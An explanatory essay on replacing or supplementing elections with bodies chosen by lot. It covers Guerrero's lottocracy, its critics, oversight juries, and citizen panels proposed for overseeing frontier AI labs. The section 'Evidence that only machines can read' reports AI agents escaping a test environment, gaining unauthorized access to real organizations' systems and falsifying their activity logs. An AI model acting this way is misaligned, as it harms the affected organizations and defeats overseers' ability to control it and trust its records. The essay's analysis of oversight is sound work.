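Guerrero argues that voters often can't tell whether their representatives are solving problems. To judge a senator's record on drinking water, a voter would have to find out what the senator did, what effect it had, and what the alternatives would have achieved. Few people have time to do this for one subject, and a legislature deals with dozens. Representatives therefore gain little by solving problems and have a good deal of freedom, which rich and well-organized interests have the motive and the means to exploit.

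Money affects who runs, because few people can afford a campaign. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, repeat Guerrero's figures for the US Congress, where nearly half the members were worth more than a million dollars and more than half were lawyers or bankers. Money also affects who wins. Guerrero thinks advertising is much better at changing how people feel about a candidate than at teaching them what a law should say, so an industry can get a friendly legislator elected without persuading anyone to support its policy. Once in office, winners need donors for the next campaign and may hope for a well-paid job afterwards. Guerrero (2025), in *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People*, argues that the interests of large donors dominate both American parties.

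*Constituency Juries* (2025), an article proposing a different use of lots, cites research that supports part of this argument. Several studies found that American policy follows the preferences of the wealthy and hardly responds to those of most other citizens, and later work found a similar pattern in some European democracies. The size of the effect is disputed. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about nine policy questions in ten, and that the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time on the rest. These studies also do not show that elections cause the bias, since wealthy people might have as much influence under another system.

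### Twenty legislatures chosen by lot

Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, the philosopher Niko Kolodny's review of the book, describes Guerrero's federal design. Twenty legislatures of 450 members would each deal with one subject, such as water quality. Members would serve three-year terms, and every year a lottery would bring in 3,000 people, 150 for each legislature, to replace those whose terms had ended. Service would be voluntary, and members would earn at least $100,000 a year, or 1.1 times their usual income if they normally earned more. An earlier version, described in Rutgers' *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, had 30 legislatures of 300 people.

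Advocacy groups and citizens' groups would submit proposals, and the 300 members in their second or third year would choose some to study more closely. All the members would then hear from experts, perhaps drawn at random from a database, and from advocates and people the policy would affect, before deliberating and voting. A separate assembly of veteran members would oversee the choice of speakers.

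Guerrero, in *The Promise and Peril of Single-issue Legislatures*, argues that dividing lawmaking by subject makes attempts at capture easier to see, lets members develop expertise, and stops politicians from blocking one measure by stirring up a quarrel about another. He concedes that somebody has to divide the budget and decide where one subject ends and the next begins, and that legislators can't trade concessions across subjects.

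### What wealthy interests could do instead

Landa and Pevnick argue that a lottery would change how wealthy groups gain influence without reducing that influence. Suppose a trade association becomes known for giving lucrative jobs to former legislators who helped it. It never has to promise anything, because new legislators can see how earlier ones fared. An elected legislator who does the association favors at the public's expense risks losing the next election. A legislator chosen by lot leaves on a fixed date regardless and so has less reason to refuse. Legislators chosen by lot could also vote themselves better pay and pensions, and voters couldn't punish them for it.

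Brazil provides some evidence that the prospect of re-election restrains officials. Its mayors can serve only two consecutive terms, and *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less money than those who couldn't. The study used audits of municipalities that the federal government had chosen by public lottery, so mayors could not arrange to be left out. The comparison with lottocracy is loose because mayors sought power and control a budget, unlike a legislator chosen by lot as one of 450.

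Guerrero would protect members with high pay and barriers against outside influence. Kolodny doubts that this favors lotteries, because elected politicians could have the same protections. A ban on later jobs is harder to apply to people chosen by lot. A government can reasonably forbid a career politician to work for an oil company after leaving office, but a refinery worker chosen by lot needs to go back to the refinery.

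Severe penalties for misconduct might work better. But Landa and Pevnick expect that many people would refuse to serve if others could punish them for their decisions, and that those who accepted would be unusually bold or ambitious. Compulsory service would solve this problem, but they think it would restrict individual freedom too much and compare it to *The Hunger Games*.

Critics also doubt that random selection avoids the influence of money on public opinion. If advertising can sway voters, it may also sway the people selected, who will have seen the same advertisements. Guerrero answers that advertisements give little guidance on the details of a law and that members will overcome their ignorance by hearing evidence. Kolodny replies that interests may have captured the experts too, and that an industry facing regulation could flood the agenda with distracting proposals. *A predictable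 critique of Guerrero's Lottocracy* (2025), a commentary sympathetic to sortition, accepts that Kolodny has a point here but criticizes Guerrero for assuming that the public can't represent its own interests without guidance.

### What term limits suggest about novices

Landa and Pevnick expect people who join a legislature without experience to rely on civil servants and lobbyists to explain existing laws and their effects. Officials who disliked a new policy could also stall until the members who passed it had left. Longer terms would give members time to learn, but also give interest groups more time to cultivate them. Designers of a lottocracy therefore have to accept a greater risk of capture by either special interests or the bureaucracy.

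Bagg cites the philosopher Lachlan Umbers for a related objection. The facilitators who trained and briefed a legislature chosen by lot would become very powerful, so every concentrated interest would try to capture them.

Some American states limit how long legislators can serve, which allows a partial test. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006), by John Carey, Richard Niemi and colleagues, reports a survey of legislators in all 50 states. It found that term limits had strengthened governors and the bureaucracy and weakened party leaders and committee chairs, but had made almost no difference to the kinds of people who won seats. This supports the worry that bureaucrats gain power when legislators serve for less time, though it is less clear whether lobbyists also gained.

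The survey relied on legislators' own impressions. Term-limited legislators have to deal with every subject, while Guerrero's would study only one. But they also have advantages, since most can stay for six years or more, and they arrive with political experience and a party to advise them.

Kolodny sees an inconsistency in the three-year term. If Guerrero's safeguards against capture work, he asks, why not draw people at 18 and let them serve for life, so that they become experts? If the safeguards don't work, three years gives a lobbyist plenty of time to get to know someone.

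### A few people deciding for everyone

The political theorists Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati, who wrote *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), would object to lottocracy even if it were free of capture. In the debate between Hennig and colleagues, Lafont said that it asks citizens to defer blindly to a tiny group whom they can't hold accountable. She also doubts that it would produce better results, because policies on vaccination or climate change work only if the public cooperates, and a debate among 450 legislators persuades only those who take part.

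Lafont and Urbinati also argue that by choosing among parties and programs, not just individuals, voters limit what their representatives can do until the next election. Kolodny estimates that under Guerrero's design, about 99.997% of citizens at any given time would have no such direct influence on policy.

Guerrero replies that a single vote almost never changes an election, whereas a citizen of a lottocracy would have roughly a 12% chance of serving at some point in life, according to *Lottocracy* (Greene, 2026), another review of the book. The 20 federal legislatures would account for very little of that 12%. They would take 3,000 new members a year from roughly 265 million American adults, so someone eligible for 60 years would have about a one in 1,500 chance of serving in one. The 12% must therefore include many other bodies, presumably state and local ones, and each would need staff,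 speakers and protection from lobbyists.

Greene adds that a lottocracy has no place for organized opposition. She cites John Stuart Mill, who thought a legislature needs members with a reason to obstruct because they keep it from groupthink. Opposition also helps prevent capture, since a party out of power gains votes by exposing a minister's favors to an industry. If a faction quietly won over a lottocracy's energy legislature, no rival party would stand to gain votes by exposing it.

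### Leaders chosen by lot in the laboratory

Lottocracy has "never really been tried at scale", Guerrero said in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Free Range Podcast Alex Guerrero*, but laboratory experiments can at least test whether people use power differently when they get it by chance.

Joël Berger, Margit Osterloh, Katja Rost and Thomas Ehrmann ran such a test with more than 800 participants for *How to Prevent Leadership Hubris?* (2020). They compared leaders who had won a competition, leaders picked by lot, and leaders picked by a mixed method in which a lot chose among the best performers. Overconfident leaders were less inclined to abuse their position when the mixed method had selected them than when they had won a competition. A plausible reason is that people who know they were lucky find it harder to believe they deserve special treatment. But the mixed method is closer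 to Florence's bags of approved names than to Guerrero's open lottery, and a faction could interfere in deciding who counts as a top performer.

In *Inspecting the Emperor's Clothes* (1998), Alexander Haslam and colleagues gave small groups a survival problem to solve. Groups with a randomly chosen leader did better than groups that had gone through a process to select one.

Other experiments favor elections. Luca Corazzini and colleagues found in *Elections and Deceptions* (2014) that groups were better off with elected leaders than with assigned ones, but only when the candidates had campaigned, apparently because people dislike breaking promises. Jordi Brandts, David Cooper and Roberto Weber found in *Legitimacy, Communication, and Leadership in the Turnaround Game* (2015) that elected leaders were better than randomly selected ones at helping a group recover from poor cooperation.

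These experiments provide little evidence about capture, because no outsider tried to bribe or threaten the leaders, who held power only briefly and over small sums. The results are mainly about arrogance and persuasion, which matter less for a juror who votes yes or no than for someone who runs a group and divides its earnings.

### Bagg's case against lawmaking by lot

Bagg shares much of Guerrero's view of elections but thinks lawmaking is the wrong job for people chosen by lot. Legislators have to decide what to discuss, and each choice affects others, since money spent on hospitals isn't available for schools. He thinks even gifted people would need years of training to form independent opinions on everything a legislature considers. During those years they would make allies, join factions and absorb the outlook of the people around them, much as career politicians do. Shorter terms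 would prevent some of this, but members would then depend more on whoever briefed them.

Bagg argues that single-issue legislatures only move the problem, because somebody would still have to rank the subjects and divide the money. That would probably happen out of public view, whereas parties fight over such questions at least partly in the open. He has more sympathy for a second chamber, chosen by lot, that approves or rejects what an elected chamber passes. But judging whether a law is wise requires knowing how it fits with many others, so he expects that members would mostly follow the parties.

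Bagg argues that lottocracy's larger possible rewards don't make it a reasonable choice over modest oversight, even for bold reformers. He distinguishes the risk that a reform fails while it is being introduced from the risk that remains after it succeeds. A willingness to gamble can justify accepting the first risk. But lottocracy also carries the second, because its members would depend on the people who inform them for as long as the system lasted, and this would keep reducing its benefits.

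### How an oversight jury would decide

Bagg would instead ask randomly selected citizens whether a particular decision by officials shows signs of capture. Jurors would have to serve, as in a trial, but for no more than a few weeks. Opponents of the decision would argue that officials had favored a private interest over the public one, and its defenders would answer. An outside group might start a case by appealing a decision, or the law might send every decision above a certain size, such as a large merger or defense contract, to a jury. If the jurors found capture, they could overturn the decision or pass it to judges, experts or legislators for further review.

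The legislature would set the standard of proof for each type of case. Challengers to a defense contract might have to show beyond reasonable doubt that the winning firm had manipulated officials, while challengers to a large merger might only have to show harm to the public interest. Bagg points out that people can often recognize a bad outcome without knowing the best one. For example, most jurors couldn't design an auction for broadcast frequencies, but they can see that a telecom company shouldn't bribe the auctioneer.

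In a summary of his article, Bagg says the threat of review matters even more than the reviews themselves, because it would make capture rarer to begin with. When an official approved a merger, neither the official nor the company would know who might later judge the decision.

Most objections to lottocracy are weaker against such a jury. A trade association could still reward former jurors, but hiring seven people who had all voted its way in the same week would look like bribery. Many countries already require jury service lasting days or weeks, a far smaller burden than three years in a legislature. Lafont's complaint about blind deference is also weaker, because elected politicians would still make the laws and answer for them. Landa and Pevnick would nevertheless limit randomly selected bodies to supplying information, with no binding authority over public policy.

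Sign-off power suits people chosen by lot for the same reasons. At a checkpoint, officials have already prepared the act, and the people deciding usually only have to say whether to allow it. They don't have to set an agenda or balance a budget. However, most of Bagg's juries would review decisions officials had already made, and a review is a checkpoint only if the decision can't take effect until the jury approves it.

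A unanimous jury can be very weak or very strong protection against a faction, depending on what happens when the jurors can't agree. Suppose a faction has already won over an agency, and a 12-person panel reviews the agency's decision. As in the Athenian calculation, 30% of the jury pool is loyal to the faction and everyone else is opposed. If the jurors must be unanimous to overturn the decision, one loyal juror can save it, so it nearly always survives. If they must be unanimous to let it go ahead, one opposed juror can block it, so it almost never takes effect.

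An oversight jury can't examine capture that nobody reports. When officials have sincerely come to share an industry's outlook, there is no bribe or secret promise to prove, and a standard of "beyond reasonable doubt" would nearly always protect them. The two sides may also be badly matched, as when a merging company's lawyers face a small consumer group. Bagg suggests designating advocates to keep the contest fair and notes that existing anti-corruption systems sometimes repay successful challengers' costs. But a legislature friendly to the industry could keep funding for these measures low.

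### Juries for politicians, bills and nominees

Other designs also leave the drafting to professionals and the judging to people chosen by lot.

| Design | What the randomly selected people decide | Members and service | Who prepares the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-issue legislature | What the law on one subject should be | 450, for three years | Advocacy groups, then the members |
| Oversight jury | Whether a decision reflects capture | A jury, for days or weeks | Challengers and defenders |
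| Constituency jury | Whether to punish an elected representative | About 50, for three months | The representative, who must explain their actions |
| Jury for bills and nominees | Which of several proposals to adopt | 500 to 1,000, for a short term | Elected legislators |

*Constituency Juries* revives an idea that Ségolène Royal raised in France in 2006, when she was seeking the Socialist presidential nomination. She suggested that elected representatives should regularly explain themselves to citizens drawn by lot. Opponents compared the idea to the people's courts of Pol Pot and Mao, and she withdrew it within a week, although 59% of the public liked it and 34% did not.

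*Constituency Juries* proposes that each representative meet a jury of constituents every month. After hearing the representative, the jurors could censure them or trigger a recall election. A legislature of 500 would have 25,000 jurors serving at once, and the paper argues that lobbyists would find it expensive to corrupt so many people serving for so short a time. Drawing the jurors from the district that elected the representative should also give some protection against purely partisan attacks.

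That protection depends heavily on how many votes a recall requires. Suppose 45% of constituents want the representative gone whatever he says, and everyone else supports him. A jury of 50 would have a hostile majority about 20% of the time. If a new jury sat every three months and a simple majority could trigger a recall, he would face at least one hostile majority in a two-year term about 83% of the time. Requiring 34 votes out of 50 would reduce his chance of being recalled during the term to less than 1%. In countries where candidates can win with 40% of the vote, most jurors might be opponents from the start. A faction could then threaten a representative with a recall, much as interest groups threaten judges with attack advertisements.

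*Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, a draft paper, would have large juries choose among bills that elected legislators propose. Any legislator could put a bill forward, so party leaders couldn't keep an idea from reaching a jury. A commenter objected that legislators as a group could still keep bills from reaching juries, and the draft's author accepted that some risk remained. Legislators would keep emergency powers, since a jury takes time to assemble and an authoritarian executive might prevent one from meeting.

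Under the paper's proposal, the same method would fill judgeships and independent executive posts. Legislators would nominate candidates and a jury would choose among them. This would make it harder for a governing party to do what Law and Justice did in Poland, as long as its opponents could also nominate. But choosing among several candidates is more complicated than a yes-or-no vote. If each juror votes for one of five nominees and 30% of the pool is loyal to a faction, that faction's candidate wins whenever the other 70% splits evenly among the remaining four. A larger jury would make that result more certain. A second vote between the two leading candidates would remove most of the faction's advantage.

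## Randomly selected citizens as overseers of powerful AI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower improvement of frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), he proposed independent evaluators inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees, shared safety standards among labs in democratic countries, and coordination with China where possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI made the same pledge.

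Several writers want randomly selected citizens to take over part of the oversight of powerful AI. Most propose a much broader role than that of Bagg's oversight juries, which would only judge whether a decision showed signs of capture.

### A global assembly as a witness

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who helps design citizens' assemblies, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, think the labs can't simply agree to slow down. Their *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game based on a parable by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but surer meal, and then the stag escapes. The stag is a pace slow enough to make the systems safe, and the hare is the lead that one lab or country could gain by racing on. Nobody has to force the hunters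 to stay, but each needs good reason to believe that the others will.

Suppose a share of the stag is worth *s*, a hare is worth *h*, and each of the other *n* − 1 hunters stays with probability *q*. Staying is the better choice when *q*ⁿ⁻¹ > *h*/*s*. If a share of the stag is worth three hares, a hunter with one partner should stay if he thinks the partner is more than 33% likely to stay. With five partners, he has to be more than 80% sure of each one. Raising everybody's confidence could therefore make a large difference.

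The argument fails for a country that would rather race than slow down together, because trusting its rival wouldn't change its choice. It is hard to tell from outside whether the United States or China is such a country, since one that races out of distrust behaves the same way. Amodei wrote that democratic labs can't slow down by more than America's lead over China, but that limit could reflect either motive.

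Landemore and Tang agree that evaluators inside the labs could check whether a lab is keeping to its pace. But they object that the labs engage these evaluators and also define the risk thresholds, so a favorable report can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they share no common benchmark. Two labs could truthfully report that they had stayed within their limits while one built something far more dangerous. Landemore and Tang want a witness whom all sides find credible, and propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of labs and governments.

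Such an assembly would address only part of their objection. Randomly selected people from many countries are better placed than a company to say how much risk is acceptable. But they would have to rely on the same evaluators to learn what was happening inside a lab, and a Chinese official who distrusted those evaluators would have little reason to believe their findings after 150 assembly members had read them.

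The membership could also cause trouble. An assembly of 150 chosen in proportion to the world's population would have about 26 members from China and six from the United States. Either government could stop its citizens from taking part or punish them afterwards.

As a witness, the assembly would have no sign-off power. A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had described a slower process with the same limit. AI systems would first consult people worldwide, followed by online discussions, then national assemblies and a global one. Landemore had already called for a global assembly in 2023 with Andrew Sorota and Tang. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the resulting principles would bind governments only through reputation, not courts. She concedes that many signatories violate the declaration daily.

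### A council that chooses AI constitutions

An AI constitution sets out the values and instructions a lab trains its models to follow. The legal scholar Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, objects that a few private actors write these documents without formal democratic oversight. He proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, representative of the country, who would serve two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three constitutions from those submitted by labs, research organizations and members of the public with at least 100,000 electronic signatures.

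To win federal contracts, a lab would have to train its model on one of the three. Labs could give up that business, but Frazier expects few to do so, and he thinks private customers would also come to prefer approved models. The council would therefore have indirect sign-off power over what the government buys. Its task would be manageable because its members would judge texts that others had drafted.

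However, choosing three texts makes it easier for a faction to get one approved. Frazier doesn't specify a voting rule. If each member had one vote and the three leading texts won, 26 members could guarantee a place for any text they backed, because three rivals could not each win 26 of the other 74 votes. A lab that persuaded 26 members could carry on as before. A president who wanted an unusually obedient model would also need only one suitable text among the three, and could then buy from the lab that used it. Requiring each text to win approval from 67 members would prevent this, but 34 members could then block any text.

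The council's long service also removes much of the protection that random selection gives a juror. Members would serve for 27 months, including the briefing, and 100 people in such a prominent public job could hardly stay anonymous. A lab would have time to get to know them and could offer some of them jobs afterwards.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, would probably have more influence than any member. It would help compile and vet the training material, check submissions for missing parts or undue risks, and test the models trained on each constitution. It would also decide when new capabilities justified recalling the council, and could suggest amendments. Frazier stresses that it would not select constitutions.

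The secretary of commerce answers to the president, so a president could replace CAISI's leaders and thereby influence nearly everything the council learned. Experts from the AI industry would also help write the training material. The French climate convention showed how much organizers can achieve by choosing subjects and speakers, and the members of Frazier's council would depend on one federal office for far longer. Bagg's remedy, open argument between advocates for each side, would suit this council.

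### Parallel juries and the Democracy Levels

*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, warns that powerful people will lose their incentive to invest in others once machines can do the work. Antoine Vergne, in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, thinks elections are too slow to prevent this. He proposes parallel juries on safety, economic change, rights and shared global resources, with a "meta-jury" to settle conflicts between the juries. An open ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert brief.

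Vergne claims that random selection "shields against capture", but he doesn't examine how a faction might respond. It could target the meta-jury, which could overrule the others. If the ledger showed how each member voted, a briber could check that the members he paid had voted as agreed. Publishing only the totals would prevent this, as Athenian secret ballots were designed to do. Vergne describes the assemblies as "sovereign" over AI without saying which acts would need their approval. He also cites the French convention as proof that assemblies work, saying that more than 60% of its proposals are now policy, but that is true only if the count includes the many proposals that the government modified.

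*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a way to compare such plans. Its Democracy Levels framework sets milestones for organizations that want to hand decisions about AI to democratic processes, and is meant to help outsiders evaluate the results. A faction has more reason to interfere with one of these processes as the process gains power.

The table compares the three proposed bodies at the seven points where a faction can interfere.

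| Point of attack | Global assembly | AI constitution council | Parallel juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pool | Each government can control which of its citizens take part | Packing a national pool is difficult, but labs and organized groups supply the texts | Unspecified |
| The draw | Needs an organizer that rival powers trust | One draw every two years, easy to hold in public | Many draws, each needing supervision |
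| Before service | Governments may learn names through travel or online access | Names available during the briefing | Little warning if each jury is new, much more if old ones reconvene |
| During service | Pressure from home governments | Two years of access to members | A ledger of individual votes would help bribers |
| Afterwards | Punishment at home | Jobs in the AI industry | Depends on how long members serve |
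| Evidence and question | Evaluators inside labs supply the facts | CAISI vets the material and suggests amendments | Expert briefs and AI assistants |
| Bypassing the decision | No court would enforce it | Labs can refuse contracts, and the government can repeal the rule | Powers unspecified |

### What came of earlier consultations on AI

No panel chosen by lot appears to have had the final say over a frontier lab or a government's use of AI. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU's Council, brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss AI. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the residents could only influence how officials applied it or what policies followed.

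In Canada, citizens' assemblies on online speech recommended a digital regulator, an ombudsperson and more openness about automated decisions, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. A 2024 government bill proposed a similar ombudsperson but lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

Companies have run larger exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. Landemore reports that in some areas this model gave less biased answers than the standard one. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that program,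 says it never came close to what the company's reach could support. Meta organized online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality, and later held two smaller forums on AI chatbots.

These companies could still ignore the answers, so the participants' good behavior is no better evidence of resistance to capture than the French convention members' was. The exercises show that ordinary people can produce principles that a lab can train a model on, which Frazier's plan requires.

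### Who picks and pays the appointed overseers

At the end of September 2026, President Trump announced a voluntary accord with AI companies. They pledged to monitor their models internally, set up a team to verify the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and put independent oversight on their boards, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Those pledges don't settle who would choose or pay the auditors. Companies ordinarily do both through their boards.

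*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares the embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, whom Amodei had cited as a model. A bank doesn't choose whether to keep paying its supervisor. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can finally freeze a product or block a dividend. The paper argues that Anthropic's plan lacks independent pay, a ladder of escalation and a final power to act.

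All the labs would contribute to a pooled fund that pays the evaluators. The person with the authority to stop a lab would not report to its chief executive, and could block a short, published list of acts: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment.

| Overseer | Who picks them | Who pays them | What they can stop |
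|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, as pledged | The lab | No independent source announced | Nothing |
| The accord's verification team | The company | The company | Whatever managers agree to stop |
| The accord's outside auditors | Usually the company's board | Usually the company | Nothing |
| The accord's board oversight | Usually shareholders or the rest of the board | The company | In principle, anything the company does |
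| Supervisors with pooled funding | An independent body would run the scheme | All the labs jointly | A short, published list of acts |
| AI constitution council | Lot | Presumably the federal government | Federal purchases of unapproved models |

Board oversight looks the strongest on paper, but a founder who controls most of the votes, as at Meta, can replace directors who defy him. Pooled funding can secure evaluators' present pay, but they are specialists in a small field where the labs are among the main employers, so the prospect of a later job can still influence them. Overseers may also fail to use their formal powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Switzerland's financial supervisor, which had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

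Random selection can also help when choosing professionals. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this on industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment combined several changes, so it can't show how much the random assignment contributed. Far fewer organizations can evaluate a frontier model than can measure pollution, and a lab could easily build ties with every evaluator in a pool of five.

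Independent evaluators could present their findings to a jury of citizens with the power to stop a training run. The evaluators would know enough to judge the evidence but might want a job at the lab. That is an argument for leaving the decision to jurors, who would need the evaluators' help but would have little to gain from the lab.

### Persuading and profiling the members

A panel overseeing an AI company would face an unusually persuasive opponent. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donating differs from voting on a panel, where members hear rival arguments and discuss them, so the finding is better evidence that the danger exists than of how large it is.

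If both sides had equally good systems, their efforts might partly cancel out. But a lab under review may have a more capable model than anyone else, possibly an unreleased one. Panel members might also use a chatbot at home that was made by the company they were judging. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026, about one person in nine worldwide, so a panel of any size would probably include some users. A judge can tell jurors not to read news about their case, and the organizers of an AI panel would need a similar rule about chatbots.

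AI also makes it cheaper to learn about the members. The plotters in Minneapolis researched one juror online and watched her home. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) had language models infer personal traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was correct up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human researchers. Current models are probably at least as good, so a faction could quickly profile all 100 members of Frazier's council and look for those who are in debt or have a grievance.

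An AI company might already know about a member's divorce or sick child because the member had asked its chatbot about it. Using those conversations would break the company's privacy commitments and probably the law, but outsiders would find it hard to detect.

### Evidence that only machines can read

Some of the evidence is too much for any panel to read in full. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. If twelve people divided the records among themselves and spent five minutes on each, working 40 hours a week, they would need nearly six months to read them all. A random sample of 1,000 records would have only a 2.8% chance of including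 any of the four incidents if each were confined to a single record.

A panel would therefore depend on software to find the evidence and probably to summarize it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the British government used such tools to sort public input from more than 100,000 respondents before its 2023 AI Safety Summit.

The choice of tool can affect the result. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey data from 88 countries. The values expressed in the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society in the survey.

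One safeguard is to ask people to confirm what software writes in their name. The Cooperative AI Foundation's workshop report *Supercooperation* describes how the Japanese party Team Mirai accepts an AI summary of a citizen's views only after the citizen has approved it. This works because people know their own views, but a juror can't check in the same way whether a summary of 141,000 records has left out the important one.

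Panels could hear from two rival teams that search the same records with different tools. This would expose many omissions, but neither team could find what was missing from the original records. Those records may also be wrong, since the agents in the July incident falsified their own activity logs.

### Decisions too fast for a panel

Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. Assemblies lack the speed and expertise to diagnose a technical failure. In an emergency, officials should act within limits that an assembly has set in advance.

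The July incident supports this division. OpenAI engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. Specialists with full access took about two months to recognize the problem, so a jury could not have stopped the agents in time.

Other decisions about AI are slow enough for a jury. A lab plans a large training run well in advance, so a panel drawn two weeks beforehand could hear evidence and vote without much delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long each new system took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it, and setting a rule in advance for what reviewers must finish before the next step. A jury could enforce such a rule and would face a narrow question. Neither the lab nor the government could relax the rule as a deadline approached.

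### Approval that stays formal

AI can also weaken a checkpoint without anyone threatening or bribing its members. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that people may keep the right to approve decisions while the real choice moves to whoever filters the records and drafts the options. Niu's examples come from imperial China. During the Tang dynasty, emperors who wanted faster military communications began to send orders through palace eunuchs instead of the regular bureaucracy. The emperor kept his formal authority, but the eunuchs, who started as messengers, came to decide which reports he saw first and so which problems he treated as urgent.

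Software that ranks documents and drafts recommendations can take over the same role, because approving a polished draft is easier than reconstructing the evidence behind it. Even with ordinary paperwork, some assessors in Shaanxi signed minutes of discussions that never took place.

Niu tests one implication with data from many countries between 2016 and 2024. More capable and more digitized governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, even after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu thinks such governments may be better at keeping failures from becoming public. They may also have fewer failures, and the data can't easily separate the two explanations.

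A panel's record can give some warning of capture. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, because a count of stops alone can mislead. The same figure would be useful for citizen panels. If a jury approved 200 training runs without asking for any changes, either the labs were unusually careful or the jurors were signing whatever they received.

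Replacing the citizens with software would remove even this check. A government that used a simulated jury would choose the model and write its instructions, so it would in effect appoint every member. In the Canadian essay series, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticize systems that simulate public opinion instead of consulting people.

### Lots and AI-enabled coups

Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups doesn't discuss random selection. It proposes senior officials and perhaps judges as approvers, while O'Keefe proposes members of Congress. Proposals for citizen panels mainly concern the values of AI models and the pace of their development, so nobody seems to have worked out how randomly selected people might stop a leader from using obedient AI systems against his own country.

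Secrecy and speed are difficulties. A government won't readily brief 12 strangers on a weapons system, but it could draw approvers from people who already handle secrets or could be cleared to do so, such as federal judges with life tenure. If a president had appointed a third of the judges in the pool and could count on all of them, a randomly drawn panel of nine would have a loyal majority about 14% of the time. An undersecretary he had picked would be much more reliable for him. He would also have less time to pressure or win over a panel that sat for only a few cases than a permanent court.

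The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation and neglects the lasting publics that shape collective behavior. This objection is especially relevant to coups, because a panel that refuses an order and then disbands has no party, union or movement behind it. Its refusal depends on soldiers and civil servants respecting it. If AI systems have replaced them, engineers would have to build those systems so that they could not act without the panel's approval, and anyone able to remove that requirement could ignore the panel.
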